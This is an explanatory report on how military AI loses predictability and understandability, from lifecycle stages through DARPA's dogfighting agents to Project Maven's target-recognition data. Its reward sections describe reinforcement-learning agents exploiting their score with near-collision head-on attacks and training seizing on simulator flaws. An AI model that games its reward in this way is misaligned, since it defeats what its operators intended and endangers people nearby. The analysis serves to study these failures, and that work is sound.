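# Where Military AI Becomes Unpredictable or Hard to Understand, from Specification to Use

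## What predictability and understandability mean, and the stages at which they can be lost

Military AI is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) lists recruitment, training, logistics, equipment maintenance, surveillance and targeting among its current uses. Some of this software steers weapons, and some runs in decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions to a person who then decides. People want to foresee what the software will do (predictability) and to know how it works and why it produced a given output (understandability). Both terms recur when a UN group of governmental experts meets in Geneva to discuss weapons that can select and attack targets on their own.

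Holland Michel (2020) set out to define predictability and understandability in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). In plain terms, he says that AI should do what people expect, and for intelligible reasons. But "what people expect" covers several expectations, and a system can meet one while failing to meet another.

### One drone, three kinds of predictability

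In an imaginary example, a reconnaissance drone uses a model to label every vehicle in its camera feeds as a tank, truck, car or bus. The drone searches an area along a route its software picks, circles anything labelled a tank and radios the position to an artillery battery.

Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing or on its training data. Suppose a model labels 95 of every 100 vehicles correctly on the test range. If it still gets about 95 right at the front, its technical predictability is high. If it gets only 70 right, its predictability is lower, because something has changed that the tests didn't capture. An inaccurate model can still be highly predictable in this sense, for example if it labels 60 of every 100 vehicles correctly both on the range and at the front.

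Operational predictability is how far people can foresee what a system will do in a particular mission and environment. The 95 per cent figure is little help to an operator who needs to know which of the next hundred labels will be wrong, or which village the drone will be circling at noon. This problem already arises with loitering munitions, expendable aircraft that hover over an area, find a target and fly into it and explode. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued automated functions in 24 of these weapons. Their operators can anticipate the broad category of target, such as an air defence radar, and still be unsure of the exact time and place of the attack.

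Drawing on Holland Michel, Bode and Watts name three things that affect how unpredictable a system is in operation: the complexity of the task, the complexity of the environment, and the number of systems that interact. The imaginary drone will be much more predictable over an empty desert range than over a town with farm lorries, smoke and four other drones, even though its code is the same. Predictability therefore depends on where a technology is used as well as on the technology itself, and calling a weapon "predictable" without naming the place and the task conveys very little.

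Predictability of effects is how well people can foresee the consequences of using a system, including harm to civilians. A drone may label a tank correctly and circle it where its operators expected, but artillery shells fired at the tank may then set off ammunition stored next to a clinic. Foreseeing that requires knowledge of the town, which improving the model will not provide.

Understandability is how well a person with a given amount of training and time can grasp how a system works and why it produced an output. An engineer who built the vehicle model has months to study it, while the operator has had a short course and the battery commander may have half a minute. After a bad strike, an investigator has to establish why the drone behaved as it did and whether its users could reasonably have anticipated the result. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous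 Weapons*, therefore describe predictability and understandability as neither static nor universally measurable.

### Why a rare failure can be worse than a frequent one

Reliability, which in everyday use means how often a system does its job, is easy to confuse with predictability. Suppose one model of the drone keeps labelling combine harvesters as tanks. Its crew knows this and ignores tank reports from wheat fields in August. A newer model gets only one label in ten thousand wrong, but nobody knows what causes the errors. The newer model is far more reliable but less predictable, because its crew cannot tell which labels to doubt.

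Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take the same view from aviation and nuclear engineering, preferring a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. They studied AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools. One of their measures shows how much consistency can differ from success. They run each task several times, call the share of successful runs *p*, and score consistency as (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that accuracy had risen over 24 months of releases while overall reliability had improved only slightly. These agents were built on language models and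 were not weapons, so for the drone, the finding serves only as a warning.

Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as one component of reliability, and they define it more narrowly than Holland Michel does, as whether the confidence a system reports matches how often it is right. They summarize it with the Brier score, which they calculate as one minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the drone reports "tank, 0.9", the squared gap is 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same definition of predictability.

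A good score on this measure helps an operator decide which labels to check, but it does not indicate where the drone will fly. A good score on the test range also does not guarantee that the confidence figures will remain reliable in a different landscape. A supplier could truthfully call a product predictable in this sense while a commander still had most of the questions that Holland Michel raised. His recommendations included a common taxonomy and standardised metrics, according to the short notice *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*. Six years later, metrics exist, but researchers based them on a different definition of predictability.

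Correct behaviour can be unpredictable too. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, whether the outcome is right or wrong. They warn that a system with no detectable design error may still produce results that are formally correct but unwanted, and impossible to foresee at deployment. For example, if the drone's software favours routes that yield the most tanks per hour, it may keep the drone above a repair yard full of wrecked tanks all afternoon. The software would label every tank correctly, but the crew would lose the reconnaissance it needed.

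### How a model learns, and why its workings are hard to read

Machine learning has three components, according to a primer in The Conversation: an algorithm, training data and a model. For the drone, the data might be 100,000 aerial photographs in which people have labelled the vehicles. The model begins as a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which the developers set more or less at random. Each photograph is entered as a grid of brightness values, which the formula multiplies and adds through many layers. A step between layers keeps the whole formula from reducing to one simple sum. The result is a score for each possible label, such as 0.6 for truck, 0.3 for tank and 0.1 for car.

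Next the training algorithm measures the error. If the correct label is "truck", a common measure is the negative logarithm of the score for "truck", here −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. For each weight, the algorithm calculates how the error would change if that weight rose a little, and then moves the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

After one round, the score for "truck" might be 0.7 and the error 0.36. The algorithm repeats this over the whole collection many times. Developers then try the model on photographs they held back.

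No one writes a rule such as "tanks have tracks and a turret". The model can learn any pattern that lowers the error. If most of the tank photographs come from winter exercises, the model may come to depend on snow.

The finished model is a list of numbers, none of which stands for "turret" on its own. An engineer with full access can print them all and follow each multiplication for one photograph without finding a reason that a person would recognise. People call such a model a black box. They also use the term when a company withholds its code, but opening the company's files would remove only that second kind of opacity. Marijan distinguishes two remedies. Interpretability aims to let a system's operators understand how it works and the reasoning behind particular decisions, while explainability aims to give a sufficient technical account of how it reaches them, without every calculation.

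A typical explanation method trains a second, simpler model to imitate the outputs of the opaque one. For the drone, this might be a short decision tree that labels an object a tank if it has a long straight edge above a low hull. The tree is easy to read, but the network may have reached the same answer in a different way. Marijan calls such methods approximations, and cites scholars who speak of "ersatz understanding". For a crew under pressure, a tidy but mistaken explanation may well be worse than none, because it encourages trust.

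### When one property comes without the other

An opaque model can behave very regularly. Suppose engineers fly the drone a thousand times over the same kind of farmland in the same season, and its labels barely vary. The engineers can then predict the labels without being able to explain them. Soldiers have long relied on explosive-detection dogs in roughly the same way.

The campaign group Article 36 rejects that trade-off. It argues that people who cannot sufficiently understand a system cannot sufficiently predict how it will operate, and so cannot make sound legal judgements about it. It wants a treaty to prohibit such systems. The argument is strongest where conditions change. A thousand regular flights are evidence of how the system behaves over farmland in that season, but an engineer who doesn't know that the model depends on snow can't foresee what will happen in April. The argument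 is weaker for a narrow task in a setting that testers have covered thoroughly, because people can then rely largely on the system's past behaviour to predict what it will do.

Swarms present the reverse case, in which everyone involved understands the rules but may not foresee the behaviour they produce. Suppose twenty drones follow three rules: stay 50 metres from the nearest neighbour, head for unsearched ground, and go and look when a neighbour reports a tank. One drone then mistakes a combine harvester for a tank. Its neighbours converge, view the machine from a similar angle and make the same error. Each new report draws in more drones until most of the area is unwatched.

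In a study of swarm robotics, UNIDIR (2020) explains that collective behaviour may arise from interactions between individual robots, and that this behaviour then affects how people can command the swarm. Spazian and colleagues add that such hidden interactions can create feedback loops, and that they may be more likely in systems that rely on machine learning. A contribution to the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* points to an existing product, the Hunter 2-S swarming drone made by Halcon, whose advertised coordination could lead to emergent behaviour.

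### What war adds

Civilian AI has all these problems, but military AI also faces opponents who study it in order to defeat it. The drone's opponents will drape nets over their tanks, park decoys in the open and try to jam the radio link. They may also target the people involved. A paper on AI in war from the think tank Brookings (2020) argues that such systems will depend heavily on human values and interpretation, which gives adversaries an incentive to undermine the human skills behind them.

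Military data is also scarcer. Brookings describes military problems as more ambiguous than the settings that suit AI, and says reliable data about them is sparse. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, in the journal *International Security*, adds corrupted data, legal limits, classification barriers and spoofing to the obstacles. An army may have only a handful of images of a new enemy vehicle, all from one angle, while shops record millions of similar purchases a week. Holland Michel later wrote a study of such data faults for UNIDIR, *Known Unknowns*, and called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

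Secrecy keeps outsiders from testing military AI by trying to break it, as they often do with civilian products. Marijan expects military AI to remain highly classified and outside evaluation to remain difficult. Governments have reason to keep these systems secret, since details of how a system works can show an enemy how to poison its data or interfere with it. She also notes that forces in Ukraine have used commercial off-the-shelf technology, which may not have been adequately tested for war.

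Understandability also depends on how much time a person has. Spazian and colleagues distinguish deliberate targeting, for which planners have time to prepare, from dynamic targeting, which is used against targets that appear suddenly, and observe that the arrangements for human control differ between the two. An officer who can understand a drone in a two-hour planning session may not be able to understand it in twenty seconds.

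The Lieber Institute contribution remarks that an inability to predict a complex system fully can be a strength in conflict as well as a vulnerability. This complication has no real civilian counterpart. Commanders would like drones whose movements they can anticipate but the enemy cannot. A designer who varies the flight paths to confuse the enemy also makes them harder for commanders to anticipate.

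### From specification to updating

A system's lifecycle is the series of stages it passes through, from the first statement of its purpose to its use and revision. Engineering frameworks from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, often divide it into planning, design, development, deployment, operation, maintenance and decommissioning. Holland Michel's study divides it more simply into the time before, during and after employment. The stages below, for the drone, divide the early work more finely to make it easier to see where a fault enters.

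| Stage | How predictability or understandability can be lost | The check that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A goal such as "find as many tanks as possible" omits conditions that its authors took for granted, and the drone can meet it in ways that nobody wanted. | Commanders, engineers and lawyers write down the intended uses, the limits and the tolerable errors before development starts. |
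| Data collection | The photographs leave out a season, a region or a type of vehicle, so nobody can say how the model will label it. | Developers record where the data came from and compare it with the places where units will fly. |
| Training | The model comes to depend on a shortcut, such as snow, that nobody can see in its weights. | Engineers try it on altered images, such as tanks on bare earth, and treat explanation tools as clues and not as proof. |
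| Testing and evaluation | Trials in easy conditions produce a high score that reveals little about smoke, jamming or decoys. | Testers vary the conditions, repeat the runs and report when and how the system fails as well as how often. |
| Approval | Officials rely on an average score, or approve missions that the testers never tried. | A legal review and an assurance case, which links a claim about the system to its evidence, tie approval to an operating envelope: the conditions in which testers have tried the system and officials allow its use. |
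| Fielding | The drone joins a unit with other radios, other software and a crew that has never seen it fail. | The unit tests the whole arrangement and trains on known failures before it relies on the drone. |
| Use | Conditions drift away from those of the trials, and operators accept labels without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. | Commanders limit the area, duration and types of target, and operators keep the time and the means to abort. |
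| Updating | New weights alter behaviour that crews had learned to expect. | Developers repeat the tests, and officials the review, after every significant change. |

Nobody can yet carry out all of these checks in full. Spazian and colleagues concluded in 2021 that testing techniques for complex autonomous systems would need a significant overhaul, and that achieving and measuring the predictability a review depends on was still an open technical challenge. Repeated runs and confidence scores like those Rabanser and colleagues propose partly address this problem, at least for software agents. Taddeo and colleagues doubt that it can ever be fully solved, since no team can account for every source of error in design, development and deployment. They suggest borrowing a rule from safety engineering that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, but concede that the rule would not be enough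 alone. On their account, whoever approves the drone is deciding how much unpredictability to accept, and should accept less when the decisions it supports have a higher impact.

### Is the lifecycle a line?

*Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that a system leaves one stage before it enters the next and that each stage has its own responsible people. The four scholars come from law, engineering, political theory and international relations, and one of them has helped to develop frameworks of the IEEE type. They write that engineers use "lifecycle" to mean a linear progression of phases, with some cycles inside each phase. Lawyers and social scientists often use it to mean a recursive process in which technology, institutions, professional habits, legal duties and political incentives continuously affect one another.

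The disagreement matters in practice because, if responsibility sits within stages, the lawyer who reviews the finished drone and the operator who answers for its use can each blame the other. Dorsey and colleagues argue that an organisation makes many of the most important decisions for human control when it settles what the system is for and how much risk it will tolerate, long before a lawyer usually sees anything. They want the organisation to ask first whether it should use such a system at all. Incentives continue to influence people at every later stage. A ministry that has promised delivery by spring puts pressure on the testers, and a battery that gets credit for strikes puts pressure on the drone's crew. Either pressure could make the drone's behaviour harder to foresee, even though neither is a step in an engineering plan.

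They also worry that lifecycle language will become a checklist that names the stages without constraining anyone. Their main remedy is to document intended uses, operating assumptions, test methods, performance limits, human review and lessons from operations, starting in the planning phase. They would add incident reporting and reassessment after significant modifications, so that experience in the field changes later designs and purchases.

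Much of this is ordinary engineering, as they acknowledge. Record-keeping throughout a system's life is standard practice, feedback loops are routine in aviation, and the engineering lifecycle already includes governance. They describe no military system that failed because its builders thought linearly, so their case rests more on argument than on evidence. Other work gives it some support. Taddeo and colleagues had already recommended that governance centre on teams of people and machines instead of AI systems alone. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) wants armed forces to shift their attention from the model's reliability to its "cognitive fit" with the people around it.

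A strictly linear scheme can miss changes that arise in use, such as the crew's rule of ignoring tank reports from wheat fields in August. The rule compensates for a gap in the data and changes what the drone and its crew do together, just as new weights would, but the testers have never heard of it. When an update fixes the harvester problem, the crew will keep ignoring reports from wheat fields, including correct reports of tanks, until the testers learn about the rule and the crew learns about the update.

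## How goals are specified for AI fighter pilots

Specifying the reconnaissance drone meant writing down what commanders wanted. Developers of software that learns by trial and error must also turn those wishes into a score. Training then raises the score by any means the exercise allows.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, ran into this when it set out to automate dogfighting, or close-range combat between aircraft. Its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme began in 2019, and within about three years its agents had gone from simulated jets to a real one.

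### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA began with a contest in which eight teams had less than a year to train an agent to fly a simulated F-16 against another F-16. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and supplied practice opponents. In the final, on 18–20 August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other teams' agents and then won all five fights against an Air Force pilot, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The pilot, whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, "Banger", had graduated from the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors.

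Heron's agent would turn straight at its opponent and fire from the front, sometimes veering off within 100 feet of a collision, the Center for Public Integrity reported that week. In training, pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not take a gunshot at an angle of more than 135 degrees, which excludes head-on shots. The simulator enforced neither rule, and Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, says in *DARPA*, Aviation Week's report on the final, that both aircraft routinely broke these limits. Banger still thought the rules had put him at a disadvantage, because years of training had made him uncomfortable with close head-on passes and the agent had no such habits.

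### How an agent learns to dogfight

Lockheed Martin's team came second to Heron, and its agent also beat a weapons instructor 5–0, with shots from the front and the side. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team trained the agent using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a score and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher.

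The state is the list of numbers that describes the fight at one instant. It includes the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, the agent's fuel and thrust, and the health of each side. An action is a setting of the throttle and of the surfaces that roll, pitch and turn the aircraft. The agent chooses an action 50 times per simulated second, or up to 15,000 times in a five-minute fight. The reward function scores what happens, and training maximises that score. The policy is the neural network that converts a state into an action.

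Training repeats a short cycle. The policy picks an action, the simulator calculates the next state and the reward, and the software stores the result. A second network, called the critic, learns from these records to estimate how much reward will follow each action. Without some refinements, its rule is:

value of this action = reward now + 0.99 × expected value of the next action

The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights so that actions with high estimates become more likely. Lockheed's version also gives a bonus for varied actions, which keeps the agent from settling on the first tactic that works.

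The discount factor of 0.99 is part of the goal because it sets how much later rewards count. At 50 actions a second, a reward one second away keeps about 60 per cent of its weight, and a reward ten seconds away keeps less than 1 per cent. An agent with this setting therefore has almost no incentive to avoid trouble ten seconds ahead.

An agent that practised against a single opponent might learn to beat only that one, so APL had its agents fight earlier copies of themselves. When the newest version won often enough, the software froze a copy, added it to the pool of opponents and continued training (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). Heron trained its winning agent for about five weeks against a league of 102 other agents, on at least four billion training examples. Nobody could have watched more than a small fraction of that practice, so the developers influenced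 the result mainly through the score and the choice of opponents.

### What the score left out

The simulator awarded points for damage. An opponent lost health while it was inside a narrow cone projecting from the agent's nose, at a distance *d* of between 500 and 3,000 feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

The rate was 0.5 at 1,750 feet and reached its maximum of 1 at 500 feet. An aircraft also lost all its health if it dropped below the simulated floor, an altitude of 1,000 feet. Pope and colleagues describe no penalty for a collision or a near miss. The scoring therefore led agents to move in to 500 feet, the minimum distance pilots must keep from each other under the training rules. Two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour cross the last 500 feet in less than 0.3 seconds.

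Agents were penalized for hitting the altitude floor, so developers worked hard to prevent it. They had no comparable reason to train out the near-collisions. Heron's lead developer told Aviation Week that its earlier agents hit the floor in almost half of their defensive situations, so the team concentrated on getting that number to zero before the final. In the fifth fight, Banger deliberately took the combat low, and the agent stayed above the limit.

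Damage was also rare early in training, because an untrained policy seldom points the aircraft's nose within a degree or so of a moving jet. Lockheed's team therefore added smaller rewards for useful steps, known as reward shaping. It trained three policies with different rewards, plus a selector that chose among them ten times a second. The first policy earned points for getting behind the opponent. The other two, which the team called shooters, earned points for aiming at the opponent from any position, because their reward ignored the angle to its tail. The shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. Only the first policy's reward penalised getting too close, and only behind the opponent, to prevent overshooting.

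An engineer could have foreseen the head-on attacks by reading those formulas, which take up about a page, even though the networks themselves are unreadable. The reward function is therefore a good place to look for problems before training begins, though checking it is not always enough. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping is prone to encouraging unintended behaviour, and they preferred to start their agents on easy fights and gradually make the task harder. For Heron's agent, the link between reward and tactics is an inference, because its lead developer, who told Aviation Week that the league used several reward structures, did not give the formulas.

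### Putting a price on a collision

Researchers speak of reward misspecification when a reward omits or misprices something that its authors care about. Suppose, with invented figures, that a head-on attack wins 70 per cent of the time and ends in a collision 10 per cent of the time. An attack from the rear wins 60 per cent of the time and collides 1 per cent of the time. If a win earns 1 point and a collision costs *c* points, the average scores are:

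head-on = 0.70 − 0.10*c*

rear = 0.60 − 0.01*c*

| Cost of a collision | Head-on attack | Rear attack | Keeping away | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 | Head-on attack |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0 | Head-on attack, by a hair |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0 | Rear attack |
| 100 | −9.30 | −0.40 | 0 | Keeping away |

The best policy switches to the rear attack when the penalty for a collision reaches about 1.1. Above 60, even the rear attack loses points on average, so the best policy is to avoid the fight. A developer who sets a huge penalty to guard against collisions will therefore get a fighter that avoids combat.

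Whether the AlphaDogfight score was wrong depends on what the Air Force wanted from it. The training limits would not apply in a real war, and Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take the head-on shot in combat. If nobody is on board and the aircraft is cheap, a small penalty for collisions may be the right choice. But as the Center for Public Integrity pointed out, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. A drone that does so is lost too. The agents did very well in the contest they were given, but the same policy would be dangerous in a job where collisions do more harm, such as flying beside a crewed jet. Somebody has to set the penalty for each job, and that decision belongs to commanders as much as to engineers.

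### From the simulator to the X-62A

Even with the right penalty for collisions, training can still produce the wrong behaviour if the simulator is inaccurate. Suppose the penalty stays at 5, but the simulator shows the head-on attack causing collisions 1 per cent of the time instead of 10. The head-on attack now scores 0.65 in training and beats the rear attack's 0.55, though in the air it is still worth 0.20. Training is good at finding errors like this because it searches an enormous number of fights for whatever scores highest, whether the score comes from a clever tactic or a flaw in the simulated physics.

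The AlphaDogfight simulator left out several features of real air combat. Agents received exact data on both aircraft, and the damage cone replaced a gun, so developers did not have to teach agents when to fire. Heron's agent won many head-on exchanges because it held the opponent in the cone for fractions of a second longer. Some of that advantage might well disappear with the noisier data from a real radar or camera. Banger sat in a chair and felt none of the forces of a hard turn. According to Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024), the simulations also had no rules to stop agents from exceeding the F-16's structural limits. The programme added such rules shortly before it began live flights.

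Pope and colleagues at Lockheed found that the same network, given the same input on two types of graphics processor, produced outputs that differed by about a millionth. Over thousands of actions, the differences grew until some wins became losses, reducing technical predictability even though the model, opponent and task had not changed. The team suspected rounding but did not establish the cause. Trimming the inputs to six decimal places and the outputs to two made the results consistent across the machines.

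DARPA then moved its agents to the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) reports 12 flights under AI control between 1 and 16 December 2022. Some used agents from a separate Air Force project for fighting at longer range, and all the opponents were simulated. DARPA had planned to fly small aircraft first but skipped that phase, saving a year or more. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, then the programme's manager, says there were no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results. He gives no details, so outsiders cannot judge whether the differences were trivial.

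In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from collision, although 2,000 feet is four times the separation the training rules require.

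The official release reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) dates the flights to between December 2022 and September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that all 21 took place before the dogfights began, so the number of flights against a crewed opponent is unclear. Hefron said the outcome of the dogfights was classified. According to Defense One (2024), he told reporters that the purpose was to establish a safe way to test such agents. The flights achieved that, but they provide no public evidence that the agents fight better than a human in real flight.

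### Rules, safety pilots and retesting

Engineers can put a rule into the reward or enforce it with separate software. If the reward only penalizes breaking the rule, an agent may still break it when it stands to gain more than it loses. Separate software can block a command that would break the rule. The X-62A has such software, which its engineers call "safety trips". The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that it sets the permitted range of flight, helps to prevent collisions with other aircraft and the ground, and restricts the use of weapons. The Pentagon says the team also trained and tested its agents for compliance with the training rules and for clear lines of fire.

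A speaker in a DARPA video says the agents broke no training rules during the campaign. Both sides had routinely broken them in 2020, so this suggests that agents can stay within limits once engineers write them in. But the claim comes from the programme itself, and because the results are secret, outsiders cannot tell how many fights the agents lost by following the rules.

Separate software can enforce only rules that its developers can express and that rely on what the aircraft can measure. Altitude is easy to measure, but it is much harder to tell whether a distant aircraft behind the target is civilian, and a rule about that will be only as good as the sensors. The software can also create a new gap between training and use. If an agent learned to fly without it, a blocked command may put the agent in a position it never encountered in training.

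The next barrier is a safety pilot. The X-62A flew with pilots on board who could disengage the AI, and they never had to do so during the dogfights. That record is most reassuring about faults that are slow or obvious. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, argued that a human could supervise an AI in combat but that "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". He put a pilot's reaction time at a few tenths of a second and the AI's at a microsecond. The agents described here were slower than that, since Heron's issued about ten commands a second and Lockheed's 50, but even a tenth of a second is faster than most people can react. A test pilot who abandons a dangerous pass early only wastes an exercise, while a pilot who does the same in combat may lose the fight.

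Engineers also retrained the agents daily, revised the flight control laws overnight and flew the next morning, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the safety trips with letting engineers fly revised agents within hours without airworthiness problems. This arrangement is sensible for research, because the limits stay fixed while the agent changes, but it produces less evidence about any one agent. The published totals work out at about 4,800 changed lines per flight, so few versions can have flown often, and 21 flights would be too few to reveal a rare failure even for a single version. Before putting an agent into service, a programme would have to freeze one version and repeat the tests on it.

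Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said in the same video that neither civil nor military authorities had a pathway for certifying machine-learning agents in flight-critical systems, because such agents are hard to understand and verify. Lockheed's design makes its agent somewhat easier to understand. A selector switches among three policies with known purposes, so engineers can see which policy is flying at any moment, but not why it chooses a particular maneuver.

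DARPA also measured whether pilots trusted an agent to fight while they managed the wider battle. At the University of Iowa, test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jets with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical responses. Such readings can show that a pilot has relaxed, but not whether the agent is reliable enough to justify it.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2026

The Air Force plans to buy more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Kendall said ACE's results contributed to his decision to proceed. An Air Force test pilot's paper, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), cautions that the X-62A does not cover real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat. Two follow-on programmes address some of these gaps. DARPA's AIR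 studies several agents operating at once with incomplete information, and the Air Force's VENOM is converting six ordinary F-16s into test aircraft.

General Atomics builds one of the CCA prototypes, the YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025. *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*, by Taylor, describes a test in which the company connected the aircraft's flight controls to Sidekick, mission software from Collins Aerospace, through a government-owned interface standard. A person at a ground station switched on the autonomy and sent mission-level commands during a flight of more than four hours. The work is divided differently than in the dogfights. The person sets the task, the mission software works out how to carry it out, and an autopilot keeps the aircraft stable. General Atomics has published much less about how Sidekick chooses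 its actions than Lockheed did about its dogfighter, so outsiders cannot inspect Sidekick's goals in the same way.

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, injuring no one. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that General Atomics traced the accident to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and that flights resumed after safety reviews and software changes. The company's president said the fault lay in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

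On the manufacturer's account, no combat agent chose a bad tactic, and the accident is not evidence of a misspecified reward. It more closely resembles a mismatch between a simulator and the real aircraft. An autopilot relies on a numerical description of the aircraft it controls, and if the weight or balance in that description is wrong, a command that is correct for the described aircraft produces the wrong movement in the real one. The manufacturer's finding is too brief to show whether ground tests could have caught the error, but it does show why testers need to check the whole aircraft. Even a perfect dogfighting policy would not have prevented the crash, and this aircraft had no safety pilot to take over.

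In September the Air Force was preparing to try its CCAs and their autonomy software in an exercise called Emerald Flag, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test*. By 1 December a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay over the Mojave Desert, according to Stassis (2026), *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. The missile was real but the target was digital, so the test did not include the kind of opponent that is hardest to simulate, one that can hide, jam the aircraft's sensors and do something the simulator's developers never thought to include.

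## Data and training in target recognition, from Project Maven to Ukraine

Heron's dogfighting agent could learn from billions of examples because a simulator generated them. Models that recognise targets in images learn mostly from real pictures, and someone has to obtain and label each one. How these models later behave depends heavily on which places, seasons and vehicles the pictures show.

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. According to Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, AI experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a problem where data was plentiful and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Counting cars in drone footage fitted that description, but finding targets for artillery, which Maven was doing about three years later, does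 not. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) recounts that in the summer of 2020, soldiers at Fort Liberty in North Carolina confirmed a model's choice of a decommissioned tank in satellite images, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher.

### From footage to a working model

The first step is to collect footage. Armies have plenty from places where they already fight and aircraft they already fly, but much less from anywhere else. Maven's team trained its first models on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that several years' worth of older video, stored in cupboards, proved unusable because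 the team could not integrate it with current systems. Footage also becomes outdated when targets change. If an army welds metal cages onto its tanks, for example, older pictures no longer match the outline a drone will see.

Next, people label the footage by drawing a box around each object and naming it. Allen reports that Maven's first training sets required more than 150,000 hand-labelled images, and that the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. The team needed that many to cover different altitudes, viewing angles, image resolutions and densities of objects. The work was tedious, and Manson says that the armed services volunteers who first did it were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms then did the job with varying success. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million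 contract for labelling alone.

Wrong labels cause problems in both training and testing. During training, the algorithm treats the right answer as an error and moves the model's weights away from it. During testing, if one label in ten is wrong, a perfect model scores only 90 per cent. Labels can also be too broad. If "tank" covers both working and burnt-out tanks, training does not teach the model to tell them apart, however many pictures it includes.

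Training then adjusts the weights, as it did for the reconnaissance drone, and developers test the model on images they held back. With video, this test can easily mislead, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model can score well by matching what it has effectively memorised. Developers can avoid this by holding back whole flights or, better, whole regions. Even then, a good score shows only how well the model handles similar footage.

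### Maven's first deployment

In December 2017 the team took its models to a working intelligence unit and ran them on video from the ScanEagle, a small drone. Government Executive reports that a few days into the trial, the models correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time. After the team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days, the figure was around 80 per cent. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed Maven, explained that the area differed from the archived footage, perhaps with more scrub, fewer buildings or animals not seen in it.

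This is distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Shanahan treated it as a routine problem that a few days of adjustment would fix.

Allen reported strong praise from military users in December 2017, but the operators seem to have been less satisfied. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) writes that special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found some uses for it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

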